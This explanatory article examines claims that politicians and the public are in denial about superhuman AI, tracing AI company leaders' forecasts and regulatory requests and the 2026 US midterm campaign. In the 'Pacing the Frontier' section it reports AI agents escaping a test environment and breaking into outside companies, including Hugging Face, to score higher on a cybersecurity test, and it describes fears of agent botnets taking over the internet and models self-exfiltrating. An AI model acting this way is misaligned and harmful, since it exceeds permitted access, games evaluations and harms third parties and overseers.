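# Public and political denial about advanced AI, and whether it helps frontier development

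## What is claimed when people say the world is in denial about advanced AI?

Since about 2023, some scientists, columnists and campaigners have argued that politicians and the public are in denial about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The heads of the leading AI companies say publicly that machines may surpass people at most mental work within years and that the outcome could be catastrophic, yet parties have fought elections with little mention of it. Some who make this argument add that the silence helps the companies by sparing them laws and public pressure that might slow them down.

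Sean Thomas made this claim about Britain's 2024 general election in *AI will change everything*, a column for The Spectator (dated 16 June 2024 in its Australian edition). He asked readers to imagine a country that knew a war was coming and spent its election campaign on stealth taxes and the sale of energy drinks to teenagers. He had not heard one politician mention AI except in passing, as something that might help productivity in the health service. Yet the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had held an international summit on AI at Bletchley Park the year before. Thomas overstated his case a little, because politicians did discuss AI that spring as a source of economic growth. In May, The Spectator's leading article *Britain should embrace the AI revolution* (2024) had praised a speech in which Sunak said that AI could double productivity within a decade. But Thomas saw no sign that the parties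 were preparing for a change on the scale of a war.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as people, though some definitions are stricter than others. Tom's Guide, in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*, requires only that a system match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The physicist Max Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, uses a definition that explicitly includes AI development. This matters to his argument because a machine that can do AI research could help build its successor.

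Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Most writers call it superintelligence, a word that caused little confusion until September 2026. Then President Trump announced at the United Nations that American government documents would replace "artificial" with "super". He also signed a directive making "Super Intelligence" the executive branch's name for all AI, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. An American official who speaks of the risks of super intelligence may now be referring to ordinary AI such as a chatbot, so anyone who counts mentions of the word in speeches has to read each one in context.

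A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or judge politicians, as distinct from what they think about it. People can have a strong opinion on an issue that has little salience for them. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* cited a poll in which only 26 percent of American voters viewed AI positively, but also reported that an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group expected AI to be "background music" to worries about the economy. Pollsters measure salience best with unprompted questions, which leave respondents to name an issue themselves, because a question that names AI will draw an opinion even from someone who never thinks about it.

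### Who has made the charge

The suspicion that people avoid the idea of advanced AI because it frightens them is older than the phrase "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) listed a "Heads in the Sand" objection, that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope they cannot do it. He thought people who argued this way needed consolation more than refutation.

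The word "denier" came into use later. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) distinguishes sceptics, who doubt how likely or severe the dangers of superintelligence are, from more extreme "AI Risk Deniers", who reject every concern, even about systems already in use. The paper urges readers to call out such denial as they would in history or medicine. Some later essays apply the term "AI denialism" to sceptics in general.

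Tegmark's version, from April 2023, is the fullest. He likened the reaction to superintelligence to *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 satire in which scientists discover a comet on course for Earth and have a workable plan to deflect it, but lose out to celebrity gossip, lobbyists and political convenience. He cited a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. He then went through the replies he kept hearing: that superintelligence is impossible or a long way off, that talk about it distracts from bias and lost jobs, that it is too valuable to stop, and that China will build it if America does not. As for motives, he thought it logical that companies fear regulation and researchers fear for their funding, but he also allowed for innocent causes, such as the difficulty of picturing exponential change or of fearing what nobody has lived through.

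The asteroid comparison is weak in one respect, because astronomers can compute an asteroid's path, whereas the 10 percent figure is a collection of specialists' guesses. Tegmark also groups people who refuse to consider the risk with those who have considered it and disagree. Someone who believes that human-level intelligence can exist only in brains may well be wrong, but that person has a theory and isn't necessarily in denial.

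Others have made the complaint about particular elections. In the last days of New Zealand's 2023 election campaign, Andrew Lensen (2023) wrote in *Why ignoring the threat of AI puts everyone at risk* that the parties had offered "barely a peep" on AI, although 63 percent of New Zealanders had said in an Ipsos poll that AI made them nervous. As late as 17 September 2026, Simon Wilson (2026) asked in *Why aren't our politicians worried about AI?* what people should do when AI's own inventors warn that their machines might kill everyone.

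### Silence about AI and silence about superhuman AI

These writers had different concerns in mind when they said people were in denial. Lensen meant the effects of tools such as ChatGPT on the economy, politics and society. Thomas wrote mostly about universities and jobs, and mentioned the danger to humanity only in passing. Tegmark was concerned about superintelligence, and complained partly that people discuss jobs and bias instead. A campaign that discussed AI and jobs at length would therefore satisfy Lensen and largely satisfy Thomas, but Tegmark could see it as further evidence of denial.

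The United States had roughly that campaign in 2026, and there, at least, the silence about AI in general largely ended. In June, Emily Birnbaum and Bill Allison described in *Data centres to deepfakes* how technology billionaires were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the congressional elections to get looser oversight of AI, while voters blamed AI for their electricity bills and feared for their jobs. One academic they quoted called it the first AI election "from a substantive perspective". By August the Washington Post had found AI to be an issue in nearly 40 percent of races, according to *選民對AI焦慮成候選人聚焦政見* in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal.

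None of this shows whether anyone was discussing superhuman AI. A voter can be angry about a nearby data center, and a candidate can promise to cap electricity prices, without having a view on whether machines will overtake people. That larger question became prominent in national politics only in September. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) that a former Anthropic researcher's warning of extinction had spread widely online, and that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had called for a joint effort to "pace the frontier".

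### Three forms of denial

In *States of Denial*, the sociologist Stanley Cohen (2001) studied what people do with their knowledge of massacres, torture and famine. He developed a more exact vocabulary than the everyday phrase "in denial", sorting denials by what a person denies.

Literal denial is the claim that something did not happen or is not true. For AI, this means saying that superhuman AI is impossible, remote or a hoax. President Trump came close on 14 September 2026, when he wrote that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX", as the Los Angeles Times reported. He denied the danger but did not dispute the idea of very powerful machines, and his order on "Super Intelligence" describes their opportunities as limitless.

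In interpretive denial, people accept the facts but give them a different meaning from the one others see. Cohen's examples include officials who call the killing of civilians "collateral damage". Sunak's speech of May 2024 may be an example involving AI, since he treated the technology as a large force but then classed it as a matter of productivity. Whether that was denial depends on what else he expected, because a sincere forecast about productivity isn't denial just because it leaves something out. Trump's renaming fits less neatly, because Cohen thought of new names as euphemisms and this one is grander than the old. Still, a government that calls today's chatbots super intelligence has no separate word left for machines that surpass people.

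In implicatory denial, people accept the facts and their usual meaning, but not what follows from them. Cohen's example is a witness to a mugging who sees what is happening but feels no duty to step in. House Speaker Mike Johnson gave a similar answer in September 2026 when asked about the companies' warnings. In the remarks quoted in *The Blind Leading the Sighted*, published by Savage Minds, a newsletter hostile to him, he did not dispute the danger. He said that Congress was "less qualified" than the developers, proposed one big meeting with them, and warned that emergency rules would mean losing the race to China. Those may be good reasons not to act, and Cohen himself granted that trying to stop a mugging can be quite stupid.

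He also qualified the word in ways that people who apply it to AI tend to forget. He held that a denial can be true and made in good faith. Strictly speaking, he wrote, a statement may be called a denial only if the speaker knows, or knew, the thing in question. He was most interested in the states between ignorance and lying, in which people know and do not know something at the same time. He also held that whole societies can slip into denial without orders from above, through unwritten agreements about what people may acknowledge in public. If the parties' silence about superhuman AI is denial at all, it is probably this cultural kind.

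Cohen's idea of denial is hard to apply to superhuman AI because he wrote about events that had happened or were happening, such as the camp at Mauthausen in Austria, whose neighbours saw the smoke. Superhuman AI is a forecast, and specialists disagree about it, so a politician cannot know that it is coming in the way those villagers could have known about the camp. An accusation of denial therefore has to be about facts he can know, namely that the people building it have warned of catastrophe and that many researchers think the chance is not small.

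### Four claims in one

The full charge contains four claims, and evidence for one of them often says nothing about the rest.

The claim of denial assumes, first, that company leaders really expect advanced AI to have very large consequences, whether or not they are right. Public statements to that effect are easy to find. Late in 2026 Meta's chief AI officer wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Evidence that they do not believe it could include internal plans that assume an ordinary software business, or signs that the warnings are mainly useful to those who issue them. James O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues along these lines that technology "prophets" promote a story in which godlike AI is inevitable and only they can keep humanity safe. Vice President JD Vance told reporters that the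 companies' requests for regulation felt like "a Trojan horse", a remark quoted by The New Republic in *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*. Statements that carry legal liability deserve somewhat more trust than interviews. Anthropic listed existential risk to humanity among the risk factors in its share prospectus, according to Tom's Hardware, though lawyers include almost any conceivable risk in that section.

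The claim also requires that voters and politicians are in fact silent about those consequences. Speeches, manifestos, debates and bills that deal with superhuman AI would count against this, and so would voters who raise it unprompted. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, has put his name to a bill that would ban the development of superintelligence, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona has also called for a ban. But a few of the 535 members of Congress do not refute a claim about general silence, so testing it requires counting how many people have spoken up. The count also needs a date, because a claim that was true of Britain in June 2024 may be false of Washington in October 2026.

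It is harder to show that the silence is denial rather than reasonable doubt. Denial is a less likely explanation if the people who stay silent have never come across the warnings, or have weighed them and can give reasons for finding them weak. A sceptic who says in advance what evidence would change his mind, and changes it when that evidence appears, is not in denial in any useful sense. If politicians voiced fears in private but left them out of their speeches, that would be evidence of denial.

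The remaining claim is that the silence lets development go faster than it otherwise would. The claim fails if chips, electricity and money set the pace whatever politicians say. It also fails if political attention tends to speed development up, which is plausible, given that Trump answered September's alarm by insisting that America must stay ahead of China. O'Sullivan's argument suggests that if the story of inevitable superintelligence serves the companies, more talk about it could help them too. Evidence for the claim could include a law or an inquiry that grew out of public attention and held back a training run or the release of a model.

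The claim that silence speeds up the building of superhuman AI does not depend on the claim that the silence is denial. A legislature that keeps quiet out of honest doubt passes no more laws than one that keeps quiet out of fear, so it leaves frontier developers just as free to proceed.

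## What have the heads of AI companies said about where the technology leads?

Ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman warned in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that such a machine could wipe people out without malice, simply because it didn't care about them and was pursuing some other goal. He guessed that superhuman AI was still decades away, but he thought it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to be sure of that.

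In a follow-up post, Altman asked the American government and all others to regulate AI development. He proposed a new agency that would have companies periodically show what their systems could do. He suggested that past a certain point, the law might allow development only on computers cut off from any network. Some people worried that rules would let another country develop the technology first, and Altman replied that a little regulation was unlikely to overcome the "huge head start" of American companies. He thanked several people for reading drafts, especially Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Elon Musk, another of OpenAI's founders and now head of SpaceXAI (previously xAI), called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat", according to *Superintelligence FAQ*, an online primer, and gave $10 million for research on the danger.

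### May 2023: the Senate hearing and the Statement on AI Risk

Altman was still asking for strict rules when he testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reported that he wanted companies to obtain licences and pass tests before releasing AI models. He proposed that an American or global agency license the most powerful systems, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023).

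When Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee, its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read him his 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity and suggested that he might have had the effect on jobs in mind. Altman answered the question about jobs. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who was also testifying, told the senators that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had yet to say what was. SecurityWeek reported that Altman mostly avoided specifics when pressed. He later said that a new agency should block models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy themselves and escape from their developer's computers. Blumenthal had turned a warning of extinction into a question about employment, which is close to what Cohen called interpretive denial, and Altman went along with it.

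Altman was plainer in writing than he had been at the hearing. Six days later, he and two OpenAI colleagues wrote that it was conceivable that AI would surpass experts in most fields within ten years, and they proposed an international inspection agency for superintelligence, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which calls "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it, as did Bill Gates and two leading AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, did not sign, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly dismissed such fears.

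The sentence proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about policy could all sign it. Within weeks, Google told the Commerce Department that it preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, each in its own field, rather than to the new agency Altman had just requested.

### When they expect it

The leaders use different terms for what they expect. Amodei prefers "powerful AI", by which he means, among other things, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. In June 2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the world would probably have it if AI's abilities kept growing with computing power for "only a year or two longer". The table lists some of the leaders' forecasts alongside what their companies wanted from government at about the same time.

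| Date | Leader | Forecast | Company's position on regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman, OpenAI | AI could surpass experts in most fields within ten years | Licences for the most powerful models |
| April 2024 | Musk, xAI | AI smarter than the smartest human, probably within two years | Musk backed California's safety bill, SB 1047, that August |
| October 2024 | Amodei, Anthropic | Powerful AI possibly as early as 2026 | Laws to make companies publish and follow safety policies |
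| January 2025 | Altman, OpenAI | OpenAI knows how to build AGI and is turning to superintelligence | In May, a "light touch" federal framework |
| March 2025 | Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI in roughly five to ten years | Federal law to override state rules on frontier AI |
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg, Meta | Superintelligence "now in sight" | Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI |
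| June 2026 | Amodei, Anthropic | Powerful AI in a year or two, if the trend holds | Mandatory tests, and a government power to block releases |

These forecasts deserve some caution. Musk's two-year period ended in April 2026 without agreement that a machine had met his description, and Amodei's earliest date has moved from 2026 to 2027 or 2028. Companies raising money also have a reason to prefer early dates. Even so, Hassabis, whose forecast is the most cautious in the table, forecasts AGI by about 2035.

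The company heads did not ask for stricter regulation as their forecast dates for advanced AI came closer. In 2024, California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Musk supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the Statement on AI Risk the year before. OpenAI argued that such rules belonged in federal law. Amodei wrote two public letters about the bill and later said he had mixed feelings. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

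### OpenAI's requests in 2023, 2025 and 2026

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee. He had written in January that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, so by his own account the danger he described in 2015 was much nearer. But he asked for much less regulation than he had in 2023. He wanted one light set of federal rules, because he found it hard to imagine complying with fifty different ones. When the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be in the AI race for America to adopt a heavy-handed system of prior approval like Europe's, Altman said it would be "disastrous".

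Cruz had phrased the question to get that answer, and a licence for a handful of the most powerful models is narrower than the system he described. Altman could have drawn that distinction and renewed his 2023 request, but he didn't. In August OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom to warn against a "patchwork" of state rules, and asked readers to imagine trying to win the Space Race while state-by-state regulations held up work on transistors. Ten years earlier, Altman had thought America's lead was large enough to allow some regulation.

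OpenAI's requests grew again in 2026. In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) set out a federal framework based on the safety laws that several states had passed. Fortune (2026) reported that in August, a year after warning Governor Newsom about state rules, the company asked California to add rules to SB 53, a 2025 law that requires frontier developers to be open about their safety practices.

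The largest request came on 9 September from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough and that the United States needed mandatory national rules that would tighten as models became more capable. He called for common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and compulsory incident reports, all for the few laboratories at the frontier. He wanted Congress to act before it adjourned. The Star noted in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) that Congress had still not passed a federal framework. In the meantime, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, and Lehane admitted that the company had previously declined to endorse some of them.

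This was far from the 2025 position, but not a full return to the 2023 one. Lehane wanted governments to agree on "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. He did not propose a licence or say which official could forbid a company to release a model or continue training one.

Lehane attributed the change to "the recent jump in capabilities". That explains why OpenAI asked for more in 2026 than in 2025, but not why it asked for less in 2025 than in 2023, since its models had also improved a great deal in between. Politics probably mattered more. By 2025 Washington was treating AI mainly as a contest with China, and the Senate committee had called its hearing "Winning the AI Race".

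### Amodei on jobs and catastrophe

Amodei has given the most specific warning about work. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent. He has since repeated the jobs figure and called AI a "universal labor substitute", according to the investment site Longport. Altman expected similar disruption but was more cheerful. He wrote in June 2025 that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but that the world would be getting richer so fast that it could afford policies nobody had seriously considered before.

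At the time of his warning, Amodei was asking the government for modest measures, such as better data on AI's effect on employment. A year later, he went much further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposing insurance for workers who have to take a lower-paid job and tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs. He thought that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, much of the workforce would probably need long-term income support, which the government could fund by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax. He also saw the anger at data centers as largely an outlet for wider fears about AI and the economy.

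In January 2026, Amodei published a long essay on what he called humanity's "rite of passage". He warned of a "real danger" that superhuman intelligence would do civilization-level damage unless people intervened quickly and well (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). The law he wanted first would require frontier developers to be transparent about their safety practices (SiliconANGLE, 2026), though he did not think disclosure was an adequate response to damage on that scale.

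In June he gave two reasons for the gap. The first was that in 2023 and 2024 it was not clear what form the dangers would take, and a law written too early could have burdened companies with pointless duties while missing the real risks. He said Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety rules. The second reason was political. The measures Anthropic had asked for, such as transparency laws, limits on chip exports and the collection of labor data, were "not enough", he wrote, but they had "felt like all that was possible". A legislator who judged the danger by what the company asked for would therefore have badly underestimated how serious its chief executive believed it was.

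By June, Amodei thought the evidence had become undeniable, chiefly because Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models posed real risks to cybersecurity. He now compared AI models to aircraft. He wanted qualified outsiders to test the most powerful ones for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He wanted the government to be able to block or deter the release of a model that failed. He said stricter measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

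That month the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm on AI's effects, also raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause in development. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) pointed out that antitrust law might forbid rival companies to agree on one. Even a voluntary pause could therefore need the government's help.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into at least two outside companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. One of the companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Altman said afterwards that it might be necessary "to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to harden itself, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

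A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people had signed it, including senior executives. A few days later, Willison (2026) gave a figure of 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start his own company.

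The signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Some coverage overstated this request. 6abc headlined its report *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), but the signatories had asked for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that AI might "at some point in the future" speed up its own development so much that the world would have to set the pace.

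### "We Must Pace the Frontier" and the replies

By 12 September, Amodei believed that point had arrived. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. In January he had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", arguing that authoritarian countries would carry on.

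He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that in six to twelve months, a swarm of agents that were more capable but no better behaved could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

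Amodei's plan would let companies keep training models. He wanted each frontier developer to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, much as some banks have government supervisors on site. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the others. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevented this. An agreement with authoritarian governments would be the hardest part, since each side would have to verify the other's compliance. He thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of disaster if researchers spent it making models safe. It would also leave time for public deliberation, because society "must have a say in how this technology is used".

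Altman agreed the same day and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. A day later he differed with Amodei over the law, writing that he would welcome a federal framework but that the companies could start without one or an antitrust exemption. By 15 September he sounded much calmer, telling a conference that he was "very confident" the industry could do this safely and "disappointed by how it's been framed", as The Straits Times' *Meta’s Zuckerberg favours evaluators over slowdown for AI* reported. His remarks that week make it hard to tell how much of a slowdown he wants.

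Musk's entire public endorsement was "Dario is right", and he offered no proposal of his own. Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. He pointed to his recent plan for an industry-wide standards body that would write tests for frontier models and run the tests related to national security with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories.

Zuckerberg disagreed, writing on 15 September that every laboratory had both the responsibility and the incentive to move only as fast as it could safely train its models, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He said companies would be liable for any harm they caused, and customers would abandon AI agents that ignored their instructions. Meta had delayed its own Muse agent for several months without asking anyone else to wait. He had earlier opposed any policy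 that slowed American releases "even by a month", arguing that foreign models would race ahead in the meantime, according to Business Today's *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg says AI labs don’t need to slow down*.

Zuckerberg was closer to the others on some practical points. He called independent evaluators "industry best practice" (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*), and he urged laboratories to spend most of their computing power on serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. But he rejected an arrangement that would bind all the companies to a common pace. His argument works for harms that a customer notices or a court can price. It is much weaker for a disaster on the scale that Amodei describes, because a company that caused one could not pay for the damage.

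Heads of companies outside the top group objected for other reasons. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, described the proposed coordination as a cartel of dominant firms that wanted to set the rules for everyone else. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said safety was an engineering problem and that the country needed no new laws.

### What a voter might expect from this

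Americans who vote in November 2026 will choose a House of Representatives that sits from January 2027 to January 2029. If Amodei's June forecast is right, powerful AI will arrive during that term. A voter who believed him would expect candidates to debate whether an official should be able to block the release of a dangerous model and who should have the authority to halt a training run. She would expect them to say whether they would let rival companies agree to slow down, and what they would offer China to do the same. She would also want to know how people would live if half of entry-level office jobs disappeared within five years.

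The question of whether anyone should build superhuman AI at all underlies these. The leaders rarely put it to the public that directly, but they have come close. Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement must be pursued very carefully, "if at all", and Lehane wrote that nobody should attempt a fully autonomous form of it until it can be done safely. Because the companies disagree about who should decide such things, the voter would expect politicians to disagree too, and some of them to explain why they think the forecasts are wrong.

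## How much have parties and candidates said about superhuman AI?

By the summer of 2026, parties and candidates were saying a great deal about AI but had said very little about superhuman AI. Readers can check the party programs of 2024 and 2025 directly. The American midterm campaign of 2026 was too large to read in full, so the evidence comes from newspapers, tracking firms and an advocacy group that counted websites and advertisements. Most of these sources were looking for mentions of data centers, so their figures are limited evidence about other topics.

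### Platforms and manifestos, 2024 and 2025

Neither Republicans nor Democrats discussed superhuman AI in their 2024 platforms. Republicans gave AI two sentences. They called President Biden's executive order on AI dangerous, and promised to repeal it and support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Democrats wrote more about AI, mostly defending what Biden had already done to manage its risks.

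The Republican promise to repeal Biden's order did affect frontier developers, though the platform gave readers little sign of this. The order required companies training the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Its list of dangerous abilities included evading human control through deception. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The promise gave him some mandate to do so, but Republicans had presented the order to voters as an obstacle to innovation and a vehicle for left-wing ideas.

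Both 2024 presidential nominees had heard of the idea of an AI catastrophe. Kamala Harris said in London in November 2023 that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger the existence of humanity. She then argued that when a faulty algorithm removed a pensioner from a health plan, that was existential for that person too. Trump told the podcaster Logan Paul in June 2024 that some people thought AI would take over the human race. At their only debate, that September, Harris said in passing that America should win the race in AI and quantum computing.

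Britain's Labour Party came closer to a promise about superhuman AI. In its manifesto, published three days before the date on Sean Thomas's column about the campaign's silence, it promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That description fits the frontier developers. But Labour put the promise in its chapter on economic growth, in the same sentence as a ban on sexually explicit deepfakes, and didn't say what danger the rules were meant to prevent. The Conservatives promised money for computing power and research into safe use. The Liberal Democrats wanted a framework for regulating AI across all sectors.

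Labour won, and in the King's Speech of July 2024 the new government said it would seek "appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models. The list of bills published with the speech contained no AI bill, and ministers had not introduced one by the end of 2025. Labour had barely campaigned on the promise, which probably made it easier to put off.

AI was more prominent in some other national elections, where candidates treated it as an industry to build up. Mark Carney's Liberals, campaigning in Canada in April 2025, promised smaller firms a tax credit for adopting it. Lee Jae-myung, who won South Korea's presidency that June, made expanding the country's advanced AI one of his main promises and spoke of 100 trillion won (about $70 billion) of investment.

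A few American legislators went further than any party had. In September 2025 the senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced systems to federal tests before release. The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" and includes loss of control among the risks to test for. Blumenthal's focus had evidently shifted since his 2023 exchange with Sam Altman about jobs. But neither senator was up for election in 2026, so neither had to explain the bill to voters that year.

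### From county politics to the midterms

American candidates came to the subject of AI through data centers. According to Fortune (2025), data centers had been among the most boring infrastructure in technology for two decades and had rarely drawn public attention, let alone become a campaign issue.

Virginia, which has many data centers, was an early exception. Weigel (2025), in *As electricity bills rise, candidates in both parties blame data centers*, described an October 2025 debate in Prince William County between a Republican and a Democrat running for the board of supervisors, who both wanted to ban new data centers. In a state legislative race, each candidate ran an advertisement presenting himself as stricter on data centers than his opponent. The candidates for governor said much less about data centers, mentioning them only briefly in their one televised debate. The Democrat,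 Abigail Spanberger, wanted developers to pay their fair share for power, and the Republican, Winsome Earle-Sears, blamed high bills on Democratic environmental policy.

A year before the midterms, AI was a serious issue in some places, but people there were arguing about land and electricity. A supervisor in Prince William County can refuse a building permit but has no say in what a company trains inside the building, or in whether the company should train it at all.

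### What candidates put on their websites

On 14 August, The Washington Post published the broadest count of the 2026 campaign. According to World Journal, the Post's reporters analysed 1,200 websites of candidates still running for the Senate, the House or a governorship on 10 August. Hundreds of those candidates, across nearly 40 percent of races, had set out a position on AI or data centers.

The 40 percent is a share of races, and a race would count even if only one of its candidates had written about AI. Americans were filling a little over 500 such offices, so 40 percent is about 200 races. One website in each of those races would be a sixth of the 1,200. The true share of candidates is probably higher, since some races must have had two or more who wrote about AI, but it can't be calculated from the 40 percent figure alone.

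Even a sixth would have been remarkable for an issue that hardly existed two years earlier. Gizmodo's *Report on Candidates for Office Finds AI Is More Talked-About Than Racism* reports that candidates gave AI more space than cryptocurrency, Israel, manufacturing or racism, and only slightly less than guns. Candidates had raised AI in at least 45 states, according to Desjardins and Anderson's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*.

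The Post also divided the topic into subtopics and compared the parties. Gizmodo gave these figures:

| Subtopic | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Broad AI harms | 90% | 10% |
| Data centers | 84% | 16% |
| Use by police and the military | 77% | 23% |
| Safety of children | 76% | 24% |
| Jobs | 72% | 28% |
| Broad AI benefits | 70% | 30% |
| China and national security | 24% | 76% |

The 90 percent figure makes much more sense as the Democratic share of all the candidates or passages that dealt with broad harms. Gizmodo's wording suggests that Democrats who made AI an issue spoke of broad harms 90 percent of the time, which is almost certainly a misreading. Every pair in the table adds up to 100, and that would be very unlikely if the figures were separate rates for each party.

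The row on benefits also suggests that the percentages are shares rather than rates. Clara Ence Morse, one of the Post reporters who led the analysis, told Desjardins that Democrats were generally much more negative about AI than Republicans and much more likely to mention it on their websites. If the percentages were rates, Democrats would also be more than twice as likely as Republicans to praise AI, which is hard to reconcile with her description. If they are shares, Democrats wrote most of what candidates wrote about AI, favourable or not.

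A share doesn't show how often a subject came up. Democrats could account for 90 percent of the mentions of broad harms whether ten websites or three hundred had raised them. The only clear indication of size is Desjardins's statement that data centers were "by far" the largest part of the AI policies on the websites.

Superhuman AI is not among the subtopics. A candidate who warned of extinction would presumably have been counted under "broad AI harms", perhaps along with candidates who objected to AI-generated junk on social media. That category may therefore include some candidates who did talk about superhuman AI. Ence Morse also said that some politicians had proposed complete moratoriums on data centers "or on A.I. development". A moratorium on development would directly affect the frontier companies, but a candidate could want one because of jobs or water without ever having thought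 about superintelligence.

She added that neither party yet had a line on AI. How liberal or conservative candidates are usually predicts their positions on abortion or immigration, but it didn't predict their positions on AI. Republicans tended to write about beating China. This was the closest many of them came to discussing very powerful AI, and they treated it as a prize.

Websites are also weaker evidence than they used to be. *Candidate Websites Are Filled with AI-Written Text* (Political Wire, 2026) relays a New York Times report that campaigns short of money had been using AI tools widely, often without saying so. A candidate who asks a chatbot for a page of policies may publish a paragraph on AI that he has barely read, so some of the text behind the Post's figures may reflect very little thought.

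### What campaigns paid to broadcast

Advertisements are better evidence of what campaigns believe will win votes, because they cost money and campaigns have usually tested the message first. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reported an analysis by the public broadcaster NPR of figures from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising. In races for governor, House and Senate, campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million between January and August 2026 on advertisements that mentioned data centers. Mentions rose from a handful in January to 62 in June and about 164 in August.

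Supporters of Republicans spent over $22 million on 67 advertisements, and supporters of Democrats spent over $21 million on 127. Both sides said much the same things. In Wisconsin, a group backing the Democrat David Crowley for governor promised that he would stop AI data centers from making energy bills "skyrocket". In Florida, the Republican Byron Donalds offered to protect families from data centers that "jack up utility rates".

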